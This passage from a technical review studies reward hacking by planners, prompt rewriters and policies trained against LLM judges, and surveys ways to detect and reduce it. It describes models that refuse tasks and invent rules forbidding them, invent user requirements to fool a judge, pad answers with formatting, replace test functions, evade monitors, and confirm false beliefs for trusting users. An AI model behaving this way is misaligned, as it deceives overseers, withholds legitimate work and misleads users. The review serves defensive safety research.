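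The uplift term also has a weakness, because a planner can help the executor a great deal by giving it the answer. The coding rubric penalizes plans that simply contain the finished program, but the mathematics rubric has no such rule. In mathematics, the trained planners did about as well when they answered alone as when the executor answered from their plans. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.2% alone and 69.2% through the executor, and the gap was less than a point for the other two model families. The planners may therefore have been doing most of the solving themselves, which does no harm when the answer is right but makes the executor redundant.

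### Planners rewarded for the final answer

*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentFlow, a system much closer to a full pipeline. At each turn, the planner sets a goal and picks a tool, such as a web search or a Python program. A second module runs the tool, and a third decides whether the system has enough information. Once it does, a fourth writes the answer. All four modules are copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but training changes only the planner.

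GPT-4o compared the final answer with a reference answer and returned true or false. Every step in an attempt received the same reward, 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Training used a multi-turn version of GRPO.

Accuracy rose substantially when the trained planner replaced the untrained one.

| Type of question | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 47.2% | 57.3% |
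| General assistant tasks | 17.2% | 33.1% |
| Mathematics | 31.7% | 51.5% |
| Science | 56.5% | 63.5% |

GPT-4o also decided which test answers were correct, so these figures count any wrong answers it accepted as correct. Li and colleagues report no held-out judge or human check. Still, most of the improvement is probably real, because a judge has much less room for error when matching a short answer against a reference than when rating advice. Many of the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, so a simple program could rescore much of the test.

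The Game of 24 benchmark, in which the system has to combine four given numbers to make 24, needs more care. The published judging instruction asks whether the answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference, and any expression equal to 24 meets that condition. In one example, the untrained system was given 1, 1, 6 and 9 and answered (6 × 9) − ((1 + 1) × 15), which equals 24 but uses 15, a number it wasn't given. The paper counts this as a failure, but a judge that followed the instruction literally could accept it.

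Another example shows why a correct answer doesn't always reflect good planning. Given 1, 1, 1 and 13, the trained planner searched Google for an expression that makes 24, and the search returned (13 − 1) × (1 + 1). Li and colleagues present this as efficient use of a tool, and it is, but a reward based on the final answer is the same whether the planner works out the solution or looks it up. Developers who care about the difference would have to inspect the steps.

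*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement called Advisor Models. A small trained model reads each request and writes advice for a larger black-box model, which developers can use but not modify. During training, the program sends the advice to the black-box model before computing the reward. Developers can train the advisor with a cheap model and then use it with an expensive one.

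Advisor Models have nearly the same structure as the preamble pipeline of Alazraki and colleagues, so the same risk arises if an LLM judge supplies the reward. Those preambles also raised scores for models that the rewriter hadn't trained with, so advice that exploits a judge might carry over from the cheap model to the expensive one, along with any useful advice. This is an inference from the similar design, not a reported failure of Advisor Models.

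### PersonalPlan and its six safeguards

*PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used no judges in training. Its planner reads a programming question and a profile of the learner, then designs a lesson for a team of AI tutors to teach. The plan specifies the tutors, their tools, the steps and their order. The planner learned first from example plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then through GRPO.

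Fixed rules calculated the reward from the text of the plan, without running it. The reward depended on whether the steps could be carried out in some order, whether each tutor had the right tools, what share of the terms in the learner's profile appeared in the plan, and whether the plan used wording associated with four phases of teaching. A plan that couldn't run lost 10 points, more than it could gain elsewhere.

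A planner can exploit rules like these too. It could raise the personalization score by mentioning every skill in the profile, whether or not the lesson used them. A term inside a longer word also counts, so "JavaScript" is scored as a mention of "Java". The paper doesn't report whether the planner learned such tricks.

The paper lists six safeguards against reward hacking caused by LLM judges:

1. The model that wrote the example plans doesn't judge the results.
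2. The judge scores each aspect of a plan in a separate call.
3. Judges compare pairs in both orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie.
4. Comparisons of learner satisfaction include a reference plan.
5. The rule-based measures don't use a language model.
6. The team checked the judges against two graduate students on 100 examples before using them.

These precautions are sensible, but they protect the evaluation rather than the training. No judge contributed to the training reward, so the planner couldn't learn a judge's biases directly. Wen and colleagues don't compare results with and without any of the safeguards, so the study doesn't show that any of them was needed. The first safeguard also leaves a gap, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 helped judge satisfaction while their own plans were competing, and both beat PersonalPlan. Other models carried out all the plans, which should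 have limited any self-preference.

One result may show plans that look better than they work. The 8-billion-parameter planner beat all seven rival methods on GPT-5.4's ratings of personalization and nearly matched the best of them on teaching quality. But when the tutors carried out the plans with a simulated learner, GPT-5.4 judged that the learner had understood the material in 77% of sessions, compared with 81% to 92% for the rivals.

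With 305 test cases, the gap between 77% and 81% could be due to chance. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 92% with the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain the low result. The study also didn't measure understanding before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether training on the rules made understanding worse.

### How the evidence compares with prompts and queries

The evidence that planners exploit judges is thinner than the evidence for prompt rewriters and query writers. It comes mainly from the research-plan study, which was better designed than LinkedIn's query study in two ways: its two judges used the same kind of rubric, and it included expert ratings. But those ratings showed an overall improvement, whereas human ratings of the answers produced with trained preambles barely changed. Also, no downstream model carried out the research plans.

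The coding pipeline of Han and colleagues would be a good place to fill the gap because software tests already provide a gold measure that doesn't depend on a judge. Researchers could train one planner only on a judge's scores for its plans and another only on the judge's scores for the finished programs, then track both sets of scores against the test results. They would need a stricter judge than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that the scores had room to rise.

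## Detecting the exploitation

When a judge's scores rise during training, the developer needs to find out how much of the rise reflects real improvement. Four kinds of test can help, but each can miss some exploitation, so a careful developer combines several.

| Test | What it compares | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent score | The judge's verdicts with known answers, software tests or blind human ratings | Gains that the independent measure doesn't share | Qualities that the measure leaves out |
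| Held-out judge | Two judges' scores for the same answers | Flaws peculiar to the training judge | Flaws that both judges have |
| Patterns during training | Early and late versions of the component | New habits, and roughly when they began | Habits that were there from the start |
| Reading the prompts | The component's instructions with what the task requires | Exploits written in plain words | Wording whose effect nobody would guess |

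### An independent score: the SimpleQA accident

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case of exploitation that nobody was looking for. Su's team trained four open models with GRPO, each on four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. In some runs, GPT-4o provided part or all of the reward by comparing the model's answers to factual questions from HotpotQA with reference answers. GPT-4o also graded the answers to SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, which the team used only for testing. The models answered the questions themselves, without an upstream component such as a prompt rewriter.

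Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on HotpotQA scored about 5% on SimpleQA for the first 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% over the next few hundred. Training on HotpotQA could hardly have taught it so many new facts.

Su first checked whether each answer contained the reference answer or its main words. The table covers 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training.

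| Version of Qwen3 4B | GPT-4o marked correct | Contained the reference answer | Share of the "correct" answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.3% | 8.0% | 12% |
| Trained on a mixture of rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% | 29% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% | 85% |

The suspicious model had not improved. Ten of its answers contained the reference answer, compared with 12 of the starting model's. GPT-4o marked 47 of the suspicious model's answers correct, but 40 of those lacked the reference answer. Su's summary gives 6.7% as the share of "correct" answers that contained the reference answer, but the table shows that 6.7% is the share of all answers. The share among "correct" answers was 15%. The post doesn't explain why GPT-4o accepted only 31% of this sample when the training curve had reached 95%.

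Next, Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times to check whether the first result was a fluke. It accepted between 32% and 34% of them each time, and at least 95% of the answers got the same grade in all five rounds. This consistency suggests that the judge's errors came from bias rather than noise.

Su then read the answers and counted stylistic features. On HotpotQA, 59% of the model's answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The model's answers were also much longer.

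For the last test, Su had a language model add headings and bullet points to each answer without changing its content, then had GPT-4o grade the new versions. The table shows the share GPT-4o marked correct.

| Questions | Version of Qwen3 4B | Original answers | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Starting model | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
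| HotpotQA | Starting model | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA only | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Su concludes that GPT-4o favors structured formatting, and the starting model's gains support this. Su also concludes that the exploiting model had already found a style so well suited to the judge that any change tended to lower its score. This second conclusion is shakier, because GPT-4o's reformatting raised that model's SimpleQA score by 10 points.

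The test also has a gap, because a reformatter that knows the right answer might add it. GPT-5, the stronger of the two reformatters, produced the larger gains for the starting model. Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer. A developer who copies the test should check for the reference answer again after reformatting.

The team later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the problem since. That is weak evidence for the new prompt, since 15 of the 16 runs with the old prompt had also looked normal.

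Testing on new questions didn't expose the exploitation, because the same judge graded the answers. Searching the output for the reference answer did, but this works only when a short correct answer exists. It can also count an answer as correct when it mentions the right name and then settles on another. For gardening advice, the nearest equivalent is blind rating by people who know about plants, which costs more and needs many ratings to detect a small change.

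### What it means when two judges agree

The LinkedIn query writer's smaller gain with a held-out judge was a useful warning, but this check can fail, as Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges shows. The gold judge's scores revealed exploitation by policies trained on judges that scored immediately. But the gold judge also gave high scores to the refusals described earlier, which came from policies trained on judges that reasoned first.

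In one example, the user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, refused, added a line marking the end of its response, and praised the refusal in parentheses. It then made up a rule that forbade writing text "including essays, personal development plans, habits". The researchers read 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this strategy, but that didn't work.

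On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers to different requests, the policy ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3 in creative writing. A second policy, trained on a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, nearly matched o3 on difficult general requests as well (86.2% against 86.8%). It invented user requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real.

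A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict any of this. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 would be perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did its policies keep high gold scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, scoring immediately with a rubric | 89.7 | No |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes, by deception |
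| Qwen3 4B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes, by deception |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning without those examples | 85.1 | No |

The policies that fooled the gold judge had trained on judges that imitated its reasoning. Those judges may have picked up its errors along with its standards, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the gold judge. This is an inference, and it doesn't explain why the same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

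The earlier formula *R* = *Q* + *B*, quality plus bias, makes the general problem clear. If training changes the quality by Δ*Q*, the two judges' scores change by:

training judge: Δ*Q* + Δ*B*₁
held-out judge: Δ*Q* + Δ*B*₂

The gap between the two gains is Δ*B*₁ − Δ*B*₂. The change in quality cancels out, so the gap contains no information about whether the answers got better. A large gap is good evidence that training exploited a bias. A small gap may mean that neither judge's bias grew, or that both grew by the same amount. (All of this assumes that a point means the same to both judges.)

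The results with trained preambles suggest that shared bias is a practical concern. Adding a third or fourth language model helps only if its flaws differ from those of the others.

Developers can use other evidence to tell shared bias from quality. The best is a measure that doesn't come from a language model, such as a software test or a blind rating by experts. For tasks with known answers, a developer can look only at questions that the system got wrong both before and after training. If the judges' scores rose on those too, most of that rise is probably bias, although a wrong answer can deserve partial credit for better reasoning. A developer can also remove a suspected feature, such as headings, and have the judges score the answers again. In this study, reading the outputs would have been enough, because refusals are easy to tell apart from essays.

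### The same judges without the rubric

A held-out judge that applies the training rubric also misses whatever the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in others. The held-out judges were a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

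When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained on the stronger judge to those of the starting model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The rubrics help explain the reversal. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

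The verdicts without the rubric aren't a gold measure either. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 penalize padding, so part of the lost conciseness could reflect the panel's own bias, and no person rated these pairs. But the comparison needs only a second prompt for the same judges, and it can catch a fault in the rubric itself, like the one that first led LinkedIn's query writer to copy members' profiles.

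### Measures to track during training

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed two measures that a developer can follow while training runs. The first, the exploitation rate, looks at the rubric criteria that the training judge has begun to accept since the last checkpoint (a saved version of the model), 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly accepted criteria

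If the training judge newly accepts 40 criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject 20 of them, the rate is 50%.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

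The trend in exploitation is more informative than its level. A judge that makes random mistakes will accept some criteria that it rejected at the previous checkpoint, even if the model hasn't changed, and those mistakes count as exploitation. But random mistakes don't explain a steady rise. Results on HealthBench, a public set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, support the finding. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores was still improving at the end of training.

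The panel's explanations also show which errors to look for. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 false credits and grouped the results. In 36% of cases, the training judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, it might credit an answer that gave the signs of overwatering basil when the criterion also required a remedy. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The proportions were nearly the same for both training judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many of these errors.

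The exploitation rate requires three frontier judges at every checkpoint. The second measure, the self-internalization gap, requires none. The developer puts the rubric in the model's own instructions, has it write ten answers to each question, and calculates how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [ln *p*(answer | question) − ln *p*(answer | question, rubric)], per token

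Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.3. As training teaches the model to write as though it had seen the rubric, the gap moves toward zero. If the gap stops closing or widens again, the model has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria.

Within each run, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97). Two curves that both rise and level off will often correlate, so the timing of their peaks is a better test. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end, so it gave no reason to stop early. The gap can indicate when to stop training, but not what the exploit is. Nobody appears to have tried this method on a prompt rewriter, where the rubric usually describes the final answer rather than the rewritten prompt.

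Each training setup ran only once, and the reference scores came from language models, so the usual doubt about shared flaws applies here too.

### A testbed with planted biases

Detectors are hard to test on ordinary training runs because nobody knows exactly when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting the bias themselves. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO to follow instructions or give health advice. The reward was an ordinary judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature. That feature was certain words, a warm closing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed layout. The training program used only the total, but the researchers could track the two parts separately.

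In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues placed the start of exploitation at the first step where the share of answers earning the bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature both reached set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The thresholds for the bonus ranged from 16% to 24% of answers.

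Exploitation started between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues measured how often each feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. On both tasks, the model exploited features sooner when they were more closely associated with good answers. The evidence from six runs is only suggestive, but it points to a problem for detection, because the earliest exploits may also look the most like good work.

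The three models that exploited the bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3 on a test of instruction following that resembled the training task, while a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, which an LLM judge grades, two of those three scored higher than the model trained without the bonus.

Wang and colleagues then tested several detectors. Their own detector, an AI agent called RHDA, could read the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores from every step, but not the separate parts of the score. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed at an exploit, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down the step where the count began to rise. A simpler monitor read three answers and the model's reasoning at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately. The table shows where each detector placed the start of exploitation.

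| Task and planted feature | Actual start (range) | RHDA | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Health, warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

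RHDA's estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the layout run, where exploitation developed so gradually that its starting point is debatable. RHDA cost about five cents per run. General coding agents given the same files also found exploitation in all six runs but were less accurate about when it began. Giving the step-by-step monitor access to the scores didn't help.

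The monitor probably failed because a single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless. The problem shows only when the phrase spreads from a few answers to most of them. Perplexity filters and human readers also missed the answers written with trained preambles, because each one looked normal by itself. Prompt rewriters seem likely to produce this kind of gradual change in style, so comparing answers across checkpoints should catch it better than inspecting single answers.

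All six runs contained exploitation, so these results don't measure how often a detector would raise a false alarm. The two runs in which the model never exploited the bonus could have been used to start measuring this. RHDA sometimes found the right step but gave the wrong reason. In the health run with the planted phrase, it reported that answers were getting longer, even though it cited the phrase as evidence. A developer who acted on that explanation might add a length limit and leave the exploit in place.

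Planted biases could also help test pipelines. Prime Intellect, an AI company, rewarded a model for using an irrelevant word such as "silver", so that a simple search could show whether it had learned the exploit. A developer could secretly add the same bonus to the reward for a frozen model's answers, then see how long the prompt rewriter takes to start asking for that word. This would directly measure how well an exploit passes through the frozen model, which researchers have mostly had to infer so far.

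### Reading the prompts

When an upstream component writes prompts, people can read them. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested how much these prompts reveal. They ran GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier, in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards, and compared its prompts with the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning in the same settings.

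- In the first, half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favored following the hint.
- In the second, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. The reward favored agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice in the past and correcting those who had been skeptical.
- In the third, the model built chains of words, such as "rock, roll, dice", and had to criticize its own work. An LLM grader read the criticism, so a model that admitted flaws could lose points.

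The third setting is closest to the pipelines discussed here, because the exploit works by influencing a judge.

When GEPA's prompts led to frequent exploitation, a large majority of them described the exploit. Models trained by reinforcement learning exploited the reward at similar rates but mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. This held in all three settings. One of GEPA's prompts for the second setting told the model to look through the user's history for signs of trust or skepticism, then debunk the idea for skeptics and confirm it for believers, using terms such as "Quantum" and "Security reports". The trained models very rarely mentioned treating the two groups differently.

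The comparison somewhat favors prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them. Prior training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin and colleagues, 2025) first trained a model to admit when a cue in the question had influenced its answer, then trained it on a reward that favored following such cues. The model admitted the influence 94% of the time, compared with 12% for a model that skipped the first step.

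A prompt is also easier to repair than a set of weights. When Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the passages that described the exploit, exploitation generally fell, the flawed reward fell, and the true reward rose. The rest of the prompt could still contain useful advice.

The method has several limits:

- In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much of the flawed reward as reinforcement learning did. GEPA may therefore miss exploits that training would find.
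- If a model already exploits the reward before optimization, the prompt doesn't need to mention it. This happened in an early version of the word-chain setting, where the model often left out the criticism without any prompting.
- Deleting the obvious passage sometimes left others that had a similar effect. An instruction to use jargon like "Neurological" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' false beliefs, even with nothing left in the prompt about believers.

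The last problem matters most for judge biases such as a preference for headings. A request for headings isn't suspicious, so a reader can easily spot it without realizing that it accounts for most of the gain. Having a language model read the prompts doesn't avoid this problem, because the model Singhal and colleagues used also flagged some of the original requests.

### Why some prompts are readable and others are not

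GEPA's prompts were always at least partly understandable, but some of the trained preambles in the study by Alazraki and colleagues turned into repeated phrases and meaningless characters. This is because the two methods produce new text differently.

If an odd string of characters pushes the frozen model toward answers that the judge scores highly, reinforcement learning rewards it as readily as a sensible instruction. Over thousands of small updates, the component's output can drift far from ordinary language, especially when the KL penalty is as small as it was in that study.

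Agrawal and colleagues use an ordinary language model to write GEPA's prompts so that the optimizer can learn general rules in words. The scores determine which prompts survive, but they don't change the model. It almost never writes gibberish, so there is rarely any gibberish to select.

Some prompt optimization methods can still produce unreadable text. GCG, which uses gradients to choose each token for its effect on the model, can produce strings that look random. Biddulph and Carroll expect GEPA's prompts to stay readable unless someone trains the optimizer model to write unreadable ones. They also suggest improving the optimizer with reinforcement learning, which could weaken the guarantee of readability because the optimizer would then be a trained upstream component itself.

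Developers who plan to deploy a trained rewriter can still use GEPA as a probe, by running it with the same frozen model and judge and reading the resulting prompts for exploits that the reward allows. Biddulph and Carroll found that GEPA produced better results when shown examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning, so a trained rewriter's outputs might help GEPA describe what that rewriter has learned. A prompt full of requests for headings would be a reason to examine the rewriter further, but a prompt without exploits wouldn't prove that the rewriter has learned none.

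### A worked audit of a prompt rewriter

Suppose the developers of the gardening assistant have trained its prompt rewriter for 400 steps, and the training judge's scores have gone up. Suppose also that a point means the same on every scale. The audit below uses invented numbers and starts with the comparisons that take the least work.

Before training, the developers need to save a copy of the untrained rewriter, set aside several hundred requests, and choose a strong held-out judge from another company. They can also run an exposure audit to predict which of the training judge's flaws the rewriter is likely to find. During training, they can follow *Rubric Dropout* (2026) and have both judges grade the same answers every 20 steps. They then track the held-out judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of rubric criteria that the training judge accepts and the held-out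 judge rejects.

By the end of the audit, the developers have these average scores out of 10:

| Version | Training judge | Held-out judge | Gardeners, rating blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriter | 6.4 | 6.1 | Not rated |
| Untrained rewriter | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Trained rewriter | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Trained rewriter, requests for headings deleted | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.2 |

**1. Comparing the trained rewriter with the untrained one shows how much of the gain came from training.** On the training judge's scores, the trained rewriter beats having no rewriter by 1.4 points and the untrained one beats it by 0.2, so training accounts for 1.2. If the untrained rewriter had scored 7.7, training would have added almost no gain to audit.

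**2. The next step is to read about 30 prompts with their answers, from early and late in training.** Refusals, leaked answers or changed questions would be reason enough to stop and fix the reward. Here the developers find none of these, but they notice that many of the late prompts ask for headings. They count these prompts at each checkpoint and find that the share rose from 8% at step 100 to 71% at step 250, just when the training judge's scores rose fastest. If requests for headings had been equally common before training, they couldn't explain the gain.

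**3. The developers look at the held-out judge's scores.** These rose by 0.7, compared with 1.2 for the training judge's. The gap suggests exploitation, but even the 0.7 rise may not reflect better answers. If the held-out scores had fallen, the developers would have had a reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Equal gains would have been encouraging but inconclusive, because the judges could share a bias. The developers also have the held-out judge compare the trained and untrained rewriters' answers without the rubric. If it preferred the untrained rewriter's answers, they would need to revise the rubric before training again.

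**4. Delete the suspicious requests and run the frozen model again.** The training judge's score drops from 7.8 to 7.0 and the held-out judge's from 7.0 to 6.7, so the gain over the untrained rewriter is now 0.4 on both judges. If the scores had stayed the same, the developers would have to search the prompts for a cause other than headings. The drop shows that both judges reward headings, but not whether they should, since headings may help readers.

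**5. People can rate the answers without knowing which version produced them.** Gardeners rate three versions' answers to 200 requests. If the difference between two versions varies from request to request with a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error on the average difference is 1.96 × 2/√200, or about 0.28. The trained rewriter's 0.4-point lead over the untrained one is therefore unlikely to be chance. Removing the headings doesn't change the gardeners' average rating. Headings could still raise their ratings by up to about 0.28 points, but not by the 0.8 points they add to the training judge's scores.

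In this example, a third of the training judge's gain is real. The held-out judge also overstated the improvement, because it partly shares the preference for headings. The developers can keep the rewriter if they remove the requests for headings from its prompts. If the gardeners had also rated the answers with headings about 0.8 points higher, the training judge's preference would have matched theirs, and the requests should stay. If the gardeners had rated the trained rewriter's answers no higher than the untrained one's, with or without headings, the developers would have no evidence that training had helped and should go back to the untrained rewriter.

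## Reducing the exploitation

Developers can try to reduce exploitation by changing the judge, the reward, the training run or the limits on the component. Most of these remedies have worked in at least one experiment. But many of the experiments used models trained to answer questions directly, so applying the results to a prompt rewriter or planner takes some guesswork.

### Training the judge to ignore its biases

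Zhou and colleagues trained judges to resist the twelve biases in their benchmark. They started with pairs of answers in which the better one was known, and had GPT-4o write additional bad answers that displayed a bias, such as a wrong answer with an impressive citation. They first trained the judge to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each bias, then trained it with GRPO, adding 1 point for a correct verdict and subtracting half a point for a badly formatted one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

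| Version of the judge | Correct on unaltered pairs | Correct on altered pairs | Correct verdicts overturned by the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Trained on ordinary pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Trained with biased answers added | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

On four general tests of judging, the last version scored only 0.7 to 3.7 points below the one trained on ordinary pairs, but it still beat the untrained judge on all four.

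After training, however, the judge did better on altered pairs than on unaltered ones, whereas a judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. The biased features mostly appeared in the worse answers in the training data, so the judge may have learned to count them against an answer. The difference could also come from the researchers' filtering of the altered pairs, which may have left the clearer cases. If the judge does penalize these features, a prompt rewriter trained on its scores could gain by removing headings and citations even where they help the reader.

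In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to resist misleading claims about which answer is popular. Each question had two possible answers and came with a claim that, say, 90% of people choose one of them. The claim supported the right answer half the time, so the model could gain nothing by always following or always opposing it. The reward also included a bonus for resisting a misleading claim and a penalty for following one.

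On 432 new questions, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70.1% to 83.3% with misleading claims of popularity, and from 77.0% to 84.4% with no claim. The training carried over well to irrelevant information and slightly to appeals to authority, but not to position bias. Training only on misleading claims made the model more likely to abandon its answer when the claim was correct, because it had learned to distrust popularity instead of ignoring it.

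Both studies measured robustness on fixed inputs, not against a policy in training. The fine-tuned checker of Huang and colleagues also looked better on fixed inputs but then failed during training. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* leaves open-ended judging to future work. Like the repair by Zhao and colleagues, which taught a judge to reject empty openings, this kind of training may not cover exploits that differ from its examples.

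A judge can also keep learning while the policy trains. In their survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, Hu and colleagues describe WebRL, which trains its reward model on the policy's outputs so that the reward model keeps up with new behavior. They still consider robustness under sustained optimization an open problem.

### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges' scores weakens a bias that only some of them have. If a request for headings earns 1.2 extra points from one judge, 0.9 from another and none from a third, it adds only 0.7 to the average. Averaging does not weaken a bias that all three share. The developer also pays for three verdicts instead of one.

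*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides the best evidence on weaknesses that judges share. In some of its training runs, the model lost reward when a judge flagged a response as exploitation. In the three runs analyzed to study this, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the model learned to evade it. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The margins of error are wide, but a panel of all four judges would probably have become less accurate too.

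Agreement between judges can also add little accuracy on difficult cases. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of agents that can take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, compared two judges with human labels. Each judge alone matched the human labels in 19 of 25 difficult cases (76%). When the two judges agreed, they matched the labels in 18 of 23 cases (78%). The inputs were fixed, and the sample is tiny.

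*TAPR* trained its prompt rewriter on the average of two judges' scores, but without a gold measure, it can't show whether averaging reduced exploitation.

### Fixed rules, known answers and execution

When developers know what an exploit looks like, they can write a rule against it, as LinkedIn's team did for copied profile text. Rules require few resources and a component can't get past them with persuasive text, but each rule covers only the exploit it describes.

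A broader remedy is to use a program instead of a judge for anything a program can check. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. In some runs a program checked the final answer, and in others a 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored it from 1 to 5 after reading the correct answer.

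With no limit on how far training could move the larger model from its starting point, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 72.9% when the program scored its answers and fell to 1.9% when the judge did. So giving a judge the correct answer doesn't make it as safe as a program. The judge was very weak by current standards, and a stronger one would probably have narrowed the gap.

Developers can train upstream components by running the whole pipeline and checking the final result, as Han and colleagues did for half of their planner's reward. Checks that rely on execution can still have loopholes. In Wong and colleagues' coding tasks, the model learned to replace the function that was supposed to test its program.

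### Why closing one loophole can open another

A rule removes one source of unearned reward, but training still reinforces whichever remaining outputs score best. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy exploited, the policy soon learned to exploit another.

GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose a rewriter writes four prompts for the basil question and the answers are equally good. Two plain prompts lead to scores of 6, one that asks for a confident tone leads to 6.4, and one that asks for headings leads to 7.2. The average is 6.4, so the request for a confident tone has an advantage of zero and training doesn't reinforce it. If a rule then cancels the bonus for headings, the scores become 6, 6, 6.4 and 6, and the request for a confident tone has an advantage of 1.5, slightly more than the request for headings had before. The judge's preference for confidence is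 the same in both cases, but training reinforces it only after the rule removes the larger bonus for headings.

Biases can also overlap. Wang and colleagues, who planted biases to test detectors, call a judge's biases "deeply entangled" and treat them as one combined term in its score. A rule against headings, for example, may leave bold text and numbered steps, which appeal to the same preference. Developers need to recheck the gold measure after adding a rule, even if the original exploit has disappeared.

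### Rubrics that change during training

The rubric can be updated during training as new exploits appear. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information and write long answers with citations. Before training, another model searched the web and wrote a rubric for each question. During training, GPT-4.1 read the current rubric and several new answers from the model being trained, then wrote additional criteria.

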